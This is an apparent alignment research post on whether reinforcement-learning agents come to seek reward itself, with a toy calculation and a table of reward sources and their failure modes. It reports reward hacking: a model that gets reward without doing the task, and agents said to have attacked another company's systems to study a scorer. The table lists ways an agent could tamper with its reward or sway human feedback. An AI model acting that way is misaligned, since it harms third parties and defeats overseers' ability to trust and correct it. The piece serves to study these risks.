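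Selecting for one trait also selects for any trait that reliably accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only at the charger, and the charger is the only red object in the building, then training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the charger and seeking red objects. The rewards alone can't determine which of these the robot will pursue when they require different actions.

This refutes the general claim that agents come to want whatever training selects them for, but it doesn't show that they rarely come to want reward. Animals could hardly have pursued reproductive success directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on a lot of text about reward and training before its reinforcement learning begins. If its reasoning sometimes considers what will earn a high score, and that reasoning leads to high scores, training can strengthen it from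 the start.

Evidence from people is mixed too. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that merely made them feel they had solved the Riemann hypothesis. But many people, if they could have only one, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself. Another commenter describes a prisoner who chooses to be tortured to death rather than reveal a secret. Byrnes replies that the prisoner may still be following reward, because people have an innate drive to feel admired and social rewards are real rewards. This may be true, but if any sacrifice can count as the pursuit of some other reward, such cases can't show whether people pursue reward.

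Byrnes says his conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. An agent might treat people ruthlessly because it is thinking about its reward, or because ruthless behaviour earned reward in the past and now seems right to it. The result for the people is the same. The distinction matters more to someone trying to predict or change the agent's behaviour. An agent that pursues reward will take up a new way of getting it as soon as it learns of one, whereas an agent with settled habits may ignore it.

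### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A small calculation shows how training could produce either kind of agent. Suppose a policy can earn a reward of 1 on a task either by following a habit that works only on that task or by working out what will earn reward and doing that. If it does neither, it fails and earns 0. At the start, it follows the habit 20% of the time, reasons about reward 2% of the time and fails 78% of the time.

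One adjustable number governs how likely each of these is, and training changes the numbers in small steps along the gradient of the expected reward. If there are several tasks, each task has its own number for the habit and for failure, but reasoning about reward has a single number that all the tasks share. By the time failures have fallen to just under 1%, the probabilities are:

| | Habit | Reasoning about reward | Failure |
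|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| After training on one task | 98.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After training on twenty tasks | 1.2% | 98.0% | 0.8% |

The gradient strengthens a successful approach in proportion to how often the policy already uses it, so with one task the habit grows faster than reasoning about reward. With twenty tasks, every task increases the shared number for reasoning about reward, while each habit is strengthened only by its own task. In this example, reasoning about reward overtakes the habits if there are more than 10 tasks (20% / 2%). If it started at 0.2% instead of 2%, it would need more than 100.

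*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its own mathematical toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The paper hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. One comment on the paper suggests another reason, which is that an agent that thinks explicitly about reward may be more likely to discover effective strategies, even if it is not good at this at first.

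These results depend on the agent applying what it learns about reward in one task to other tasks. The calculation above assumes that everything it learns about reward carries over. If the agent had to learn to reason about reward separately in each task, adding tasks would give this approach no advantage.

The outcome also depends on the starting probabilities. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it finally learns. With one task, both approaches in the calculation earn the same reward, so the habit becomes dominant only because it starts with a higher probability. What a language model learns before reinforcement learning could therefore affect its eventual goals as much as the reward function does.

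The behaviour of trained systems doesn't show how often this happens. Metoyer's agents earned much less reward than they could have, so they didn't pursue it efficiently. Shafayat and colleagues' language model came to get its reward without doing the task, by answering almost every question the same way, but training could have strengthened that habit without the model ever thinking about reward.

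The OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems in July 2026 come closer, because their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked. But an agent might study a scorer to find out what the task requires. A clearer test would let a model either complete the task without reward or get the reward without completing the task. The model would have to know about both options, and its training should not already have taught it which to choose.

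### What each location makes easy

An agent that pursues reward will look for weaknesses in how its reward is produced, while an agent with habits will exploit only those that it came across in training. The weaknesses themselves depend on where the reward comes from:

| Source of the reward | What it makes easy | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the environment | Comparing agents on the same task | Somebody has to write the code for each environment, and may reward the wrong thing |
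| A fixed reward function inside the agent | Moving the agent to a new environment without designing a new reward | It may not suit the new environment, and the agent may be able to change its inputs |
| A reward function that the agent can revise | Adapting to circumstances that the designer didn't foresee | The agent can make its reward always high, unless it has to judge changes by a standard that it can't alter at will |
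| A person's verdict on an action before its consequences | Rejecting a harmful plan in time | The agent can't learn strategies that the person undervalues |
| Measured outcomes | Finding strategies that experts would have rejected | The agent can raise the measurement without improving the outcome, or improve it by harmful means |
| People's answers and feedback during learning | Correcting mistakes in the reward function | The agent can influence the answers, choose whom to ask or avoid asking |
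| What people would have said without the agent's influence | Preventing the agent from steering what it learns | Somebody has to define the imaginary situation, and the agent has to work out what people would have said in it |
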